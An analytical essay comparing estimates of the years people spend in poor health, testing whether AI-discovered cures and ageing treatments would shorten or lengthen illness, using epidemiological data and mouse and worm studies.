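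This pattern matters for forecasts of much longer lives because few people in rich countries now die young. If global life expectancy rose to 150 and 78% of the added years were healthy, the morbidity gap would grow to about 27 years. If life expectancy in rich countries rose to 150 and only half of the added years were healthy, their gap would be about 47 years. A treatment that slowed ageing could change people's health at every age, so these figures aren't predictions. But they suggest how many years people could spend in illness if medicine kept adding years no healthier than those it adds now.

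The share of life spent in poor health fell in about 15% of countries, none of them high-income. Hay and colleagues accept that whether compression has occurred depends on the measure, but they still conclude that expansion is widespread, because the number of years in poor health rose almost everywhere.

Compression can also mean that people become more alike in the age at which their health fails. This happened in most of the world between 1990 and 2019, according to a research summary from ICREA, a Catalan research institution. It did not happen in high-income countries, and among people aged 65 or over the differences grew in every region.

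### Why other studies give smaller gaps

Garmany and Terzic (2024), in *Global Healthspan-Lifespan Gaps Among 183 World Health Organization Member States*, used the World Health Organization's estimates for 2000 to 2019. They put the global gap in 2019 at 9.6 years and the American gap at 12.4 years. Permanyer and Bramajo used the 2019 round of the Global Burden of Disease study and estimated a global gap of 9.4 years.

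| | Period | Years of life gained | Healthy years gained | Healthy share of added years | Gap at the end (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hay and colleagues | 1990–2023 | 9.2 | 7.2 | 78% | 10.7 |
| Garmany and Terzic | 2000–2019 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 83% | 9.6 |
| Permanyer and Bramajo | 1990–2019 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 84% | 9.4 |

Part of the difference arises because the estimates cover different years. For 2020, Hay and colleagues estimate a gap of 10.4 years worldwide and 13.2 in the United States. Both figures are still 0.8 years above Garmany and Terzic's for 2019, and health is unlikely to have changed that much in a year. Most of the remaining difference must therefore come from the data and models.

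Permanyer and Bramajo's figures imply a global life expectancy of 66.5 years in 1990, nearly two years more than in Hay and colleagues' paper. Later revisions to the data or a different way of averaging countries may explain the difference, which is as large as the whole increase in the gap since 1990.

The studies all show that people gained more healthy years than unhealthy ones, and that the added years were less healthy than the years people already had. But these findings aren't independent, because two of the studies use the same project's estimates, and the World Health Organization's figures for illness draw partly on that project.

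The gap adds up fractions of years, so Garmany and Terzic's description of it as the number of years people live with disease is misleading.

The results for the United States are particularly poor. Between 2000 and 2019, American women gained 1.5 years of life but no healthy years, while men gained 2.2 years of life and 0.6 healthy years. The gap between total and healthy life expectancy was also 24% wider than the country's life expectancy would predict, so longer lives alone don't explain it.

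### How certain the increase is

For each figure, Hay and colleagues produced at least 250 estimates consistent with the data and reported the range containing the middle 95%. Deaths are much easier to count than illness, so the range for global life expectancy in 1990 is only 64.5 to 64.8 years, while the range for HALE is 53.5 to 57.9.

The ranges for the gap are therefore wide, at 6.7 to 11.2 years in 1990 and 8.2 to 13.7 in 2023. They overlap so much that the ranges alone don't show that the gap grew. Hay and colleagues acknowledge that the ranges for individual countries overlap too. They say they base their conclusion on finding the same trend nearly everywhere, rather than on statistically significant changes in particular countries.

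The overlap between the ranges for 1990 and 2023 is weaker evidence against an increase than it appears, because many errors affect both years equally. If the weight for back pain is too high, for example, it inflates the gap in both years but has much less effect on the difference between them. The range for the global increase is 1.3 to 2.6 years, well above zero. The range for the change also excludes zero in 148 of the 204 countries, including every high-income country.

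Life expectancy grew by 14%, while the gap between life expectancy and healthy life expectancy grew by an estimated 16% to 28%. Even the low end of that range exceeds the growth in life expectancy, so the share of life spent in poor health rose across the whole range.

Permanyer and Bramajo tested whether morbidity had expanded or been compressed within countries, and none of their results were statistically significant. They worked from the published uncertainty ranges for each year, so they probably couldn't allow for errors shared by the two years they compared. If so, their test would have made the changes look less certain than they were.

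The trend in 203 countries is also weaker evidence than it may seem. The estimates share models and disability weights, so a single error could push most of them in the same direction. Rising life expectancy would also normally widen the gap, so we would expect an almost universal increase even if people's health at each age had changed little.

Some national figures look doubtful. The Dutch gap rose from 10.2 years in 1990 to 13.2 in 2010, then fell to 12.3 by 2020. In neighbouring Belgium, it rose from 9.9 to 11.4 and then 11.7 over the same years. The American gap grew by 0.2 years between 2010 and 2020, but by 0.8 between 2021 and 2023. Chronic illness doesn't usually change that fast, so new data or changes in the models may explain part of the movement.

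### Whether better detection explains it

Better diagnosis could exaggerate the trend in these estimates, as it can in national figures. Hay and colleagues reply that the project adjusts for differences in definitions and models trends over time to remove such effects, but they concede that real changes in illness are still difficult to measure.

If people in 2023 had spent the same share of life in poor health as in 1990, the gap would have been about 10.0 years instead of 10.7. Better detection would therefore explain the whole increase in that share if it accounted for about 6% of the health loss recorded in 2023. It would have to account for about 18% to explain the whole increase in years spent in poor health.

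An error of 6% is plausible, given how much of the data comes from models. An error of 18% is less plausible, but possible for conditions such as depression and back pain, which researchers mostly measure by asking people how they feel. The reported uncertainty ranges do little to rule out such errors, because they can't include a bias that the researchers don't know about.

### Whether illness has become milder

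Each disability weight is the same in every year and country. If a disease becomes less disabling, HALE captures the improvement only if researchers have evidence that patients have moved into a milder category with a lower weight. Such evidence is often missing, and Hay and colleagues acknowledge that the weights might not fully reflect changes in severity over time.

The weights are also poor at capturing external help. Someone who moves to a building with a lift still has the same condition, so the same disability weight applies. Hay and colleagues recommend investing in rehabilitation and assistive technology, but their measure might miss much of the benefit.

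This makes it very hard to tell Gruenberg's expansion from Manton's dynamic equilibrium, in which the added illness is milder. If the average condition had become about 18% less severe since 1990 and the weights had not reflected the change, the true health loss would have been the same in 2023 as in 1990. That is an improvement of only about 0.6% a year.

There is some evidence that older Americans' diseases became less disabling between the early 1990s and the late 2000s. In Spain, however, years with severe disability increased. If illness has become more severe elsewhere and the weights also don't reflect this, the true gap has grown by more than 1.9 years.

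The global estimates count against absolute compression, which would require a large error in the recorded trend. To decide between Gruenberg and Manton, researchers would need to measure the severity of the same conditions in the same way for decades. Hay and colleagues call for more health surveys and for measures that respond better to changes in severity.

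## Which medical advances have reduced years of illness

Hay and colleagues also divided the global morbidity gap by cause, giving each condition a share in proportion to how much health living people lose to it. The five largest groups of conditions account for 57% of the gap. The table compares them with the forecasts in Amodei's essay.

| Cause | Years of the gap, 2023 | Main conditions | In Amodei's forecasts |
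|---|---|---|---|
| Musculoskeletal disorders | 1.8 | Low back pain | Not named, apart from autoimmune diseases |
| Mental disorders | 1.6 | Depression, anxiety | Cures for most mental illness |
| Sense organ diseases | 1.1 | Age-related hearing loss | Not named |
| Unintentional injuries | 0.9 | Falls | Not named |
| Other non-communicable diseases | 0.8 | A mixed group that includes birth defects and dental disease | Genetic diseases |
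| All other causes | 4.5 | Cancer, heart disease, infections, diabetes, dementia and others | Mostly named |

Cancer and heart disease, both in the bottom row, each account for at most about 0.8 years of the gap, although they are among the most common causes of death. Cancer causes far more loss of healthy life through early death than through illness. In Africa, disability makes up only 1.8% of the healthy life lost to cancer, according to *Burden of cancer in Africa, 1990–2023*. For all conditions worldwide, the share is 35.4%. Disability's share of the cancer loss is probably higher in rich countries, where patients live longer with the disease.

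If AI eliminated everything in the bottom row, the gap would fall from 10.7 years to 6.2. Curing all mental illness as well would reduce it to 4.6. But that assumes people would live no longer than they do now. Without cancer and heart disease, they would live longer and have more years in which to get a bad back or lose their hearing.

Amodei guesses that depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress can all be cured or treated very effectively. He expects this to come from new drugs, more precise tools for measuring and changing neural activity, ideas from AI research, and better behavioural therapy. He used to build probes for studying small groups of neurons, but says he isn't an expert in psychiatric disease. If he is right, most of the 1.6 years could be eliminated, and lifespan would increase too little to offset the gain.

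Amodei makes no specific forecast for back pain, hearing loss or falls, but he could reply that he never meant his list to be complete. One of his predictions covers "most other ailments", most of which he thinks will be easier than cancer and Alzheimer's. He also argues that "everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows" from a few general discoveries. The methods that produce a cancer cure might also let doctors regrow worn cartilage or the sensory cells of the inner ear.

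That may turn out to be true, but recent progress has mostly reduced deaths. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* estimates that, after adjusting for age, the rate at which people lost years to early death fell by 18.7% between 2010 and 2023, but the rate of disability didn't fall. In those years scientists developed CRISPR gene editing and mRNA vaccines, two of the discoveries Amodei cites. Hearing has hardly improved since 1990. *Global burden of complete hearing loss in people aged 70 and above* estimates that complete hearing loss in this age group went from 829 cases per 100,000 in 1990 to 778 in 2023, a difference well within the margin of error.

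New tools take years to become treatments, so this doesn't refute Amodei. But part of his evidence that other ailments are already declining is a fall of more than 50% in deaths from heart disease, which doesn't measure how many people are living with it.

### Heart disease

Chernew and colleagues tried to identify which diseases accounted for the fall in disability among older Americans. For each disease, they calculated how life expectancy at 65 would have changed if only deaths from that disease had changed. They also estimated how much the disease raised the chance of being disabled. They then put the later figures for that disease into the earlier data and recalculated disability.

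| Source of the change, 1992–2008 | Disability-free years at 65 |
|---|---|
| Heart disease and stroke | +0.85 |
| Vision problems | +0.28 |
| Cancer | +0.23 |
| Alzheimer's and Parkinson's diseases | −0.13 |
| Diabetes | −0.20 |
| Unexplained fall in disability | +0.65 |
| Everything else | about +0.1 |
| Total | +1.8 |

Changes in heart disease and stroke made the largest difference, but they also added 0.33 years with a disability, according to ThinkAdvisor's *5 surprises from the book of disability free life 2* (2015), which describes a draft of the study. In total, they added about 1.2 years of life, 72% of them free of disability. In 1992, 65-year-olds could expect to be disabled for about half of their remaining years, so the added years were healthier than the ones people already had. Total years with a disability fell only because improvements elsewhere outweighed the increase from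 heart disease and stroke.

Heart disease became less common and less disabling. The share of older people ever diagnosed with it fell from 29.5% to 22.9%. Having heart disease raised a person's chance of disability by 11 percentage points in the early 1990s, but by only 6 points by the late 2000s.

To estimate how much of this was due to medicine, Chernew and colleagues used a model called IMPACT, which multiplies each treatment's effect in clinical trials by the number of extra patients who received it. In 2009, about 229,000 fewer older Americans died of heart disease than would have died at 1992 death rates. In the model, treatment accounts for 51% of the reduction. Statins, which lower cholesterol, account for about 17% of the reduction, beta-blockers after a heart attack for 11%, and better hospital care for only 8%. Changes in risk factors account for another 44%, mainly lower cholesterol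 and blood pressure among people not taking drugs for them, partly offset by more diabetes and obesity.

On that basis, Chernew and colleagues credit heart treatments with 0.26 disability-free years, or about three months. They cautiously assumed that treatment didn't make existing heart disease any less disabling. But the trials measured deaths, and the researchers had to assume how those related to disability. Pfizer, which sold the best-known statin, helped fund the research.

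The trend was less favourable in Britain, where Gondek and colleagues found that the share of people of a given age with coronary heart disease stayed level or rose between the 1950s and the early 2010s. British doctors had the same kinds of drugs, but longer survival apparently kept the number of patients up.

### Cataract surgery

A cataract clouds the lens of the eye, and surgeons treat it by replacing the lens. The operation doesn't lengthen life, so any disability it removes reduces the years spent in illness. Between the early 1990s and the late 2000s, the share of older Americans who had had cataract surgery rose from 20% to 33%, while the share with vision problems fell from about 40% to 25%.

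Both trends could have some other cause, so Chernew and colleagues also followed individuals from one year's interview to the next. They compared people who had surgery between interviews with people who didn't, adjusting for age, other diseases, and each person's sight and disability the year before. After surgery, 55.5% of patients had no disability, compared with a predicted 52.0% if the same people had not had surgery.

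Multiplying the 3.5-point difference by the 13-point rise in surgery gives a fall in disability of about half a percentage point across the older population. That is roughly a quarter of the improvement associated with better sight, and amounts to 0.08 disability-free years, or about a month. The true benefit could be larger, since this estimate covers only the first year or so after each operation.

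The effect of surgery on disability could also be lower, because surgeons may prefer to operate on healthier patients, whose disability would have progressed more slowly anyway. Several clinical studies found that patients saw better after surgery but didn't score higher on general quality-of-life questionnaires. Those questionnaires cover different things from the disability survey, which might explain the conflict, but the effect on disability is much less certain than the effect on sight.

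Cataract surgery was already an established operation in 1992, and the gain came from giving it to more people. The same is largely true of statins.

We don't know how much a similar treatment for hearing would achieve. Zaninotto, Di Gessa and Head (2020) report in *Vision and Hearing Impairments in Relation to Disability-Free Life Expectancy* that 50-year-olds in England and the United States with both poor sight and poor hearing could expect up to 12 fewer disability-free years than people with neither impairment. Restoring both senses would presumably give back only some of those years, because conditions such as diabetes damage sight and also disable people in other ways.

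### Longer survival with cancer

Amodei expects AI to eliminate most cancer, and researchers have estimated what would happen if it disappeared altogether. They remove cancer deaths from the life table and cancer's share of illness from the survey data, then recalculate. *The impact of long-term conditions on disability-free life expectancy* (Lourida, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 studies, some of which used this method while others compared people with and without a disease.

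One of them, based on a Danish survey from 2000, covers several diseases. The table gives the years an average 65-year-old would gain. "Healthy" means free of long-standing illness.

| Disease removed | Men: years of life | Men: healthy years | Women: years of life | Women: healthy years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Coronary heart disease | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Stroke and related diseases | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
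| Chronic obstructive lung disease | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Diabetes | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Removing cancer adds more healthy years than removing any other disease in the table. It also adds the most years of illness, 0.8 for men and 0.9 for women. At any one time, few people are ill because of cancer compared with the number it eventually kills. The people who no longer die of it go on to get arthritis, heart disease and dementia at the usual rates. (The smaller figures are very uncertain. For men without diabetes, the healthy gain could be anything from −0.3 to 0.7 years.)

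Nine of the ten cancer studies in the review found an effect in the same direction. The exception is a Brazilian survey of 907 people, which isn't credible on this point. It implies that eliminating any one of six diseases would give 60-year-old women between 9.7 and 11.6 more disability-free years. The six gains add up to more than 65 years, so the method must be counting much of the same disability several times.

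These studies model the complete absence of cancer. Longer survival after treatment should add more illness than prevention would, because some survivors have lasting damage. American data on breast cancer are more encouraging. In the early 1990s, older women who had had the disease were about 4 percentage points more likely to be disabled than similar women who hadn't. By the late 2000s, there was no difference. Better treatment may have helped, but screening had also become more common, and it finds mild cancers that would have done little harm.

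### Falling rates of dementia

Dementia is the best example of a disabling disease that has become rarer at a given age. In the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948, the rate of new cases fell by about a fifth per decade between the late 1970s and the early 2010s, but only among people who had finished high school. Gondek and colleagues rate the British evidence of a decline as high quality. Dementia was also the measure on which older women in England gained more healthy years than years of life.

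No drug available in those decades prevented dementia. The most likely explanations are more schooling and better control of blood pressure and other risks to the blood vessels, so heart medicine may have helped.

In the Medicare data, however, the share of older people who reported an Alzheimer's diagnosis rose from 4.7% to 5.8%. More frequent diagnosis could explain the rise, but the average case became slightly more disabling, and it should have become less disabling if doctors had mostly been finding milder cases.

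Preventing dementia would probably reduce years of illness even though it would also lengthen life. Lourida and colleagues found that dementia and cognitive impairment generally take away more disability-free years than years of life. *Gains in Disability-Free Life Expectancy From Elimination of Diseases and Injuries*, which uses Japanese data from 2007, estimates that eliminating any one of dementia, stroke or fractures would reduce the years people spend having trouble with basic daily activities. Amodei expects AI to find a way to prevent Alzheimer's, but he thinks damage that has already happened may be very hard to reverse, so people who have the disease now would benefit much less.

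### GLP-1 drugs

Between the early 1990s and the late 2000s, the share of older Americans with diabetes rose from 16% to 24%. Hay and colleagues rank high blood sugar and high body weight as the two leading risk factors for the global morbidity gap. GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide act on both by imitating a gut hormone that reduces appetite and helps the body release insulin. Amodei mentions them as a simple treatment that has already made "huge progress".

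Estimates of the benefit of reducing diabetes vary widely. Pooling four studies, Lourida and colleagues found that 65-year-olds without diabetes could expect 2.3 more disability-free years than those with it, with a range of 0.6 to 4.0. But people with diabetes also differ from others in weight, income and other ways, so diabetes may not explain the whole gap. For Australian men of 65, the estimated average gain from eliminating diabetes is 0.15 disability-free years in one study in the review and 5.8 in another. The second figure is hard to believe, because even if 40% of men eventually had diabetes, each of them would have to gain more than 14 disability-free years.

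Randomised trials are better evidence that the drugs themselves work. In the SELECT trial, published in 2023, 17,604 people who were overweight and had cardiovascular disease but not diabetes received weekly semaglutide or a placebo. Over an average of 40 months, 6.5% of those on the drug had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease, compared with 8.0% of those on the placebo. Deaths from any cause were 19% lower. STEP 9, published in 2024, tested the drug on 407 people with obesity and painful arthritis of the knee. After 68 weeks, pain on a 100-point scale had fallen by 42 points with semaglutide and 28 with the placebo.

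Neither trial measured years of illness over a lifetime. If the drug kept death rates 19% lower at every age, people would live about 2.4 years longer, assuming death rates double with every eight years of age. To reduce the time people spend disabled, the drug would have to delay disability by more than those 2.4 years. The knee results make this more plausible because they show a benefit for a condition that disables people without killing them. The benefit also depends on people staying on the drug, since they usually regain weight when they stop.

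### What a set of AI-discovered cures would need

It would be convenient if prevention always reduced years of illness and treatment always increased them. Cancer is an exception to the first half of that rule and cataract surgery to the second. The more useful distinction is how much a disease disables people compared with how much it shortens their lives. Lourida and colleagues found that eliminating stroke, diabetes or arthritis would reduce years with disability, and that poor hearing and sight also cost people more disability-free years than years of life. (They include high blood pressure too, but two of the six studies on it come from the doubtful Brazilian survey.)

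The cancer studies are also evidence against Hay and colleagues' rule that cures for mainly fatal diseases compress morbidity. If AI companies mostly find such cures, we should expect more healthy years and more years of illness. If life expectancy rose by ten years and about half of those years were healthy, as with the gains in rich countries since 1990, the morbidity gap would grow by about five years. Musculoskeletal and mental disorders together account for a little over a third of the 12.7-year gap in those countries, so curing both completely would only roughly cancel the increase.

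The cures would also have to reach people. Amodei argues that medicine has an unusually good record of this, because patients generally get drugs once they exist. The spread of statins partly supports his claim, but their use among older Americans without heart disease grew by only about 2.5 percentage points a year.

A wide range of cures could still do more than these studies of single diseases suggest. Many old people have several disabling conditions at once, and only seven of the 30 studies that Lourida and colleagues reviewed looked at combinations. A woman with bad knees and cataracts may still need help with shopping if she has only an eye operation, or only a new drug that repairs her knees. On a measure that counts her as either disabled or not, neither treatment alone would add years without disability, but both together could. Slower ageing might have a similar advantage if it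 delayed many of these conditions together.

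## Whether slowing ageing shortens illness

Most of the diseases that disable and kill old people become more common with age. Many researchers who study ageing therefore think that one treatment for ageing itself would delay all of these diseases, including cancer, arthritis and dementia. *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* contrasts this approach with ordinary medicine, which treats each disease separately. If these researchers are right, the record of heart drugs and cancer treatments is a poor guide to what AI could achieve by slowing ageing.

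The economists Ashwin, Ellison and Scott (2025) reach a similar conclusion from American data. They find that health in the United States has worsened this century despite rising spending, while age-related diseases have come to dominate. These diseases cause both death and ill health, and the economists think large further gains will require treating their root causes.

Even if slower ageing delays every disease, people could spend more years ill. *Against "Extending Healthspan but Not Lifespan" as a Goal for Biogerontology* (2025) describes three possible outcomes. Take a person who would now fall ill at 70 and die at 80. If a treatment halved the speed of the whole process, the person would be ill from 140 to 160. If it delayed illness and death by the same number of years, the person would still be ill for ten years. Or it could add years only at the end, when the person is already ill.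 The paper argues that the outcome is largely a matter of chance, and that doctors should offer the treatment in all three cases because the alternative is to let patients die.

### How much longer treated rodents live

Amodei's evidence that ageing can be slowed includes drugs that raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. The best trials of such drugs use mice. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026) describes a US government programme that tests each candidate drug on genetically mixed mice in three laboratories. Fourteen drugs or combinations have lengthened the mice's lives. The best single drug is rapamycin, which doctors give to transplant patients to suppress the immune system.

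The table compares the larger gains with those from eating less and from genetic mutations. It includes results collected by Lamming (2026), in *Bench to bedside*, and by Mullis, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of lifespan across diversity outbred mouse studies identifies multiple longevity-associated loci*.

| Treatment in mice | Gain in median lifespan |
|---|---|
| Rapamycin, highest dose in the US programme | 23% in males, 26% in females |
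| Rapamycin with acarbose, a diabetes drug | 29% in males |
| Rapamycin with trametinib, a cancer drug | 27% in males, 35% in females |
| 30% less food | 18% and 26% in two studies of females |
| Mutations that reduce growth hormone or its effects | Typically 20–40% |

These are gains in median lifespan, the age by which half the animals have died. Amodei's figure is for maximum lifespan, which Austad and colleagues consider a poor measure because the oldest age in a group depends heavily on its size. The US programme instead tests whether a drug helps more mice reach the age by which 90% of all the mice in the comparison have died. Six drugs and two combinations passed that test in at least one sex.

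The lower end of Amodei's range is therefore about right for the best drugs, if we apply it to the median lifespan of mice. The upper end looks too high. Lamming lists one trial in which rapamycin lengthened the lives of male mice by 43%, but the untreated males in that trial lived only 509 days. The treated males lived about 730 days, less than the 800 to 950 days that untreated males of closely related strains lived in other trials.

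Nine of the fourteen drugs lengthened the lives of male mice only, and one of those, canagliflozin, shortened the lives of females that began taking it in middle age. Several drugs work even when treatment starts late. Rapamycin lengthened the lives of males by 9% and females by 13% when they started it at 20 months, an age roughly equivalent to a person's sixties.

If it carried over to people, a 25% gain would add about 20 years to a life expectancy of 80. Evidence from monkeys is mixed. Rhesus macaques on a restricted diet lived longer in one long study but not in another, perhaps because the comparison animals in the second study were already thinner. Both studies found some health benefits. Lamming cites preliminary results from a trial of rapamycin in 66 marmosets, in which the treated animals lived 15% longer.

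### Whether the drugs slow ageing or prevent cancer

About 80% of the mice in the US programme die of cancer, so a drug that only prevented tumours would lengthen their lives a lot. We could easily mistake it for one that slows ageing.

Researchers checked this for rapamycin by examining mice at 22 months, before most of them would have died. They looked at ten kinds of age-related damage, including changes in the heart, liver and tendons. Nine were less common in the treated mice, and for five the difference was statistically significant. Other studies found that rapamycin delayed the loss of hearing and some mental abilities. Austad and colleagues conclude that the drug slows ageing in general, though they say the evidence is incomplete.

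Lamming is more cautious. He cites a large 2013 study of male mice that found rapamycin acted mainly on cancer and did not change the speed of ageing. Rapamycin also slows wound healing, and it made arthritis worse in guinea pigs, mice and marmosets. A drug with the same effect in people could worsen musculoskeletal disorders, which are already the largest part of the global morbidity gap.

Nobody has yet followed the health of individual mice on rapamycin until they died. Lamming finds this surprising, since at least a dozen research groups have measured how long such mice live. We therefore don't know whether rapamycin, the best-tested drug against ageing, lengthens or shortens the time an animal spends frail.

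### Why some treatments might shrink the sick share of life

Yang, Mayo and colleagues (2025), in *Compression of morbidity by interventions that steepen the survival curve*, propose a way to predict this from deaths alone. They use Uri Alon's model of damage-producing "houses" and damage-removing "trucks", which makes four assumptions:

1. Houses accumulate steadily, so the body produces damage at a rate that rises in a straight line with age.
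2. Trucks remove more damage when there is more of it, but only up to a maximum rate.
3. The amount of damage also fluctuates at random.
4. A person becomes ill when damage first crosses one threshold, and dies when it crosses a higher one.

A textbook chapter from the Weizmann Institute gives the example of senescent cells, which are damaged cells that build up with age. Immune cells kill them, but in old age there are too many for the immune cells to keep up with. As an equation, the model is:

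dX/dt = ηt − βX/(κ + X) + noise

Here X is the amount of damage and t is age. η is the rate at which damage production rises with age, β is the maximum rate of removal, and κ is the amount of damage at which removal runs at half its maximum. In youth, ηt is far below β and damage stays low. As ηt approaches β, removal has little spare capacity, and random fluctuations push damage over the thresholds increasingly often. The chance of crossing a threshold rises exponentially with age, which reproduces the Gompertz law.

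An approximate solution shows how a treatment would affect illness. The typical age at which damage crosses a threshold T is about (β − c/T)/η, where c depends mainly on the size of the random fluctuations. Subtracting the age at illness from the age at death gives the years spent ill:

years ill = (c/η) × (1/T_illness − 1/T_death)

A treatment that slows the production of damage lowers η. Since both formulas divide by η, every age and every period increases in the same proportion. Yang and colleagues call this scaling, because the whole survival curve stretches along the age axis. A treatment that speeds up the removal of damage raises β, which appears in the formula for age but not in the formula for years ill. It therefore delays illness and death by the same number of years.

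In the table below, both treatments raise the typical age at death from 80 to 100.

| | Illness begins | Death | Years ill | Share of life ill | Most deaths occur between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 70 | 80 | 10 | 12.5% | 70 and 90 |
| Slower production of damage | 87.5 | 100 | 12.5 | 12.5% | 87.5 and 112.5 |
| Faster removal of damage | 90 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 90 and 110 |

Faster removal lengthens people's lives without spreading deaths over a wider range of ages. This makes the survival curve steeper than if it had only stretched, and Yang and colleagues predict that such steepening reduces the share of life spent ill. They expect calorie restriction to stretch the curve without steepening it, a pattern called scaling, so calorie-restricted animals should spend the same share of their lives ill as other animals.

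If people lived to 150, scaling would roughly double the global morbidity gap, while delaying illness and death by the same number of years would leave it near its present size. This comparison applies only to conditions that come with ageing. Mental disorders often start in youth. If people had them at today's rates throughout a 150-year life, the part of the gap due to these disorders would grow from 1.6 years to more than three, however slowly people aged.

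However, a steeper survival curve doesn't prove that there is less illness. If doctors become better at keeping very ill people alive but don't delay the start of their illness, only the death threshold in the model rises. People then live longer and die at more similar ages, which makes the curve steeper, but they are ill for longer. Thapa, Najam and colleagues (2025) make this objection to Yang's method in *Life-extending interventions do not necessarily result in compression of morbidity*.

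Yang and colleagues tested their prediction on lifelong health records of mice, worms and flies. They report that treatments that steepened the survival curve reduced the share of life spent sick in all three.

Yang then used survival curves to look for treatments that might do the same. *Foundations of Gerophysics* (Unfried, Huai and colleagues, 2026) summarises a talk in which he identified four classes of steepening treatment from the US mouse programme, with a focus on protecting blood vessels. A search of 26 further treatments added two more classes. One is senolytics, drugs that kill senescent cells, which fit the theory well because they would act as extra trucks. But Yang selected all six classes by the shape of the survival curve, so they are candidates for future trials, not further evidence for the theory.

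### Frailty in three groups of mice

Thapa and colleagues looked for compression directly, using data on both frailty and death from three earlier mouse studies. The largest included 937 female mice on five diets. Another included 181 mice of both sexes on diets low in certain amino acids (the building blocks of protein). In the third, 90 mice received either ordinary food or a supplement called alpha-ketoglutarate.

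Researchers in all three studies used a frailty index. They checked each mouse for about 30 problems, such as hearing loss or a poor coat, scored each problem 0, 0.5 or 1, and averaged the scores. Thapa and colleagues subtracted this average from 1 to get what they call vitality, then calculated how fast each mouse's vitality fell from the age of 18 months. They took the difference between this rate and the rate at which the share of mice still alive fell. By their definition, a treatment compresses morbidity if it slows the fall in vitality by more than it slows the fall in survival.

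The table gives the results for the largest study, in percentage points lost per 100 days.

| Diet | Loss of vitality | Loss of survivors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited food | 1.5 | 12.2 | 10.7 |
| Fasting one day a week | 1.2 | 11.8 | 10.6 |
| Fasting two days a week | 1.2 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| 20% less food | 1.3 | 9.1 | 7.8 |
| 40% less food | 1.1 | 7.9 | 6.8 |

In mice on restricted food, both vitality and the share still alive fell more slowly than in mice with unlimited food. But the difference between these two rates of decline was significantly smaller in the two restricted groups, which Thapa and colleagues interpret as a sign of expansion of morbidity.

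That interpretation is doubtful, because their measure would show expansion even if a diet stretched every part of life equally. If such a diet stretched the lives of the mice with unlimited food until they died at the rate of the mice on 40% less food, their loss of survivors would fall from 12.2 to 7.9. Their loss of vitality would fall in the same proportion, from 1.5 to about 1.0. The difference between the two losses would then be 6.9, close to the 6.8 in the table, even though the frail share of life hadn't changed. The figures therefore fit Yang's prediction that calorie restriction produces scaling. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that the diet may have lengthened life and frailty in proportion.

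The finding also depends on the method of analysis. The table uses rates calculated for every 30 days of age from smooth curves fitted to each mouse's record. When Thapa and colleagues used only the days on which the mice were examined, they found no significant difference between diets in any of the three studies. The largest study had only six examinations, so this second test could easily have missed a real effect. The first test treats each age as a separate observation, but neighbouring points on a smooth curve are not independent, so the results look more certain than they are.

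The smaller studies add little. Neither showed a significant difference between treated and untreated mice in either analysis. The supplement also didn't significantly lengthen life in the data that Thapa and colleagues had, so it couldn't show what happens to illness when life gets longer. (The original experiment, which had a second group of mice, did report longer life and less morbidity.)

Thapa and colleagues mention other limits. Examinations weeks or months apart can miss a rapid decline just before death. Mice that die drop out of the vitality figures, which makes the survivors look healthier. Among the oldest mice, the pattern reversed and suggested compression, but few animals lived that long. All three studies tested diets, so drugs could have different effects.

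Dudley Lamming, who commented on a draft, disagreed with the method. He would measure how long each animal stays above a fixed level of vitality, both in days and as a share of its life. Thapa and colleagues prefer not to use a fixed level because any choice of level is arbitrary, but they plan to try his approach. It would at least measure what matters to patients, which is how much of a longer life they would spend in good health. Lamming considers it indisputable that calorie restriction gives mice more healthy time. This is compatible with scaling, in which healthy and frail time both grow.

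### Thirty groups of worms

The most direct challenge to Yang's theory comes from a study of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long that lives for a few weeks. In *The Strehler-Mildvan mortality correlation arises from changes in the variability of ageing*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised 30 groups averaging 144 worms each, one for each combination of three temperatures, five genetic types, and the presence or absence of an antibiotic.

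Every two or three days, a researcher touched each worm with a fine wire. A worm counted as healthy while it could still swim away in the normal wave-like pattern. Zhang and colleagues then compared all 435 pairs of groups and regarded the longer-lived group in each pair as having received a life-extending treatment.

| Change in the survival curve | Pairs | Pairs in which the sick share of life fell |
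|---|---|---|
| Steeper | 101 | 15 (15%) |
| Flatter | 162 | 72 (44%) |
| Other | 172 | 39 (23%) |

The sick share of life rose on average in all three rows. Yang's theory predicts that this share falls when the curve gets steeper and rises when it gets flatter, but compression was about three times as common among the flatter curves.

The two teams define a steeper curve slightly differently. Zhang and colleagues require the death rate to climb faster with age than before, while Yang and colleagues require only that the curve be steeper than a stretched version of the original. This difference can't explain the conflict, because in a longer-lived group any curve that meets the first definition also meets the second.

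Differences in how studies define illness are a more plausible explanation. Some long-lived mutant worms move very little even though they can, so they look unhealthy to a researcher who only watches them but healthy to one who touches them. *Strong inhibition of insulin/IGF-1 signaling in early-mid adulthood compresses morbidity* notes that earlier studies of such mutants defined illness by movement in various ways. Most of those studies found that the mutants spent a larger share of their lives sick, and some found no change.

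But if the theory is right, a different definition of illness shouldn't by itself reverse the result. In the model, removing damage faster delays the crossing of every threshold by about the same amount of time, so illness should take up a smaller share of life wherever we set its threshold. That holds only if the same damage both stops a worm moving and kills it, which probably isn't true for many of these worms.

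Laboratory worms eat bacteria, which can infect and kill them as they get older. Zhang and colleagues examined 3,578 dead worms and found that those with infected throats had died youngest. In the pairs with a steeper curve, the longer-lived group mainly had fewer of these early deaths. Preventing infections can make a survival curve steeper without slowing ageing, as happened in rich countries when fewer children died. The worms that escape infection live long enough to become frail. This would explain much of the conflict, and would make the shape of a survival curve an unreliable sign of what a treatment does.

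We should also be cautious about the percentages, because each group of worms appears in 29 of the 435 pairs, so one unusual group can affect many results. In pairs with a flatter curve and less illness, the shorter-lived group was especially likely to be worms with a mutation that seems to make them age faster. Almost any comparison with such worms would show a large gain in health.

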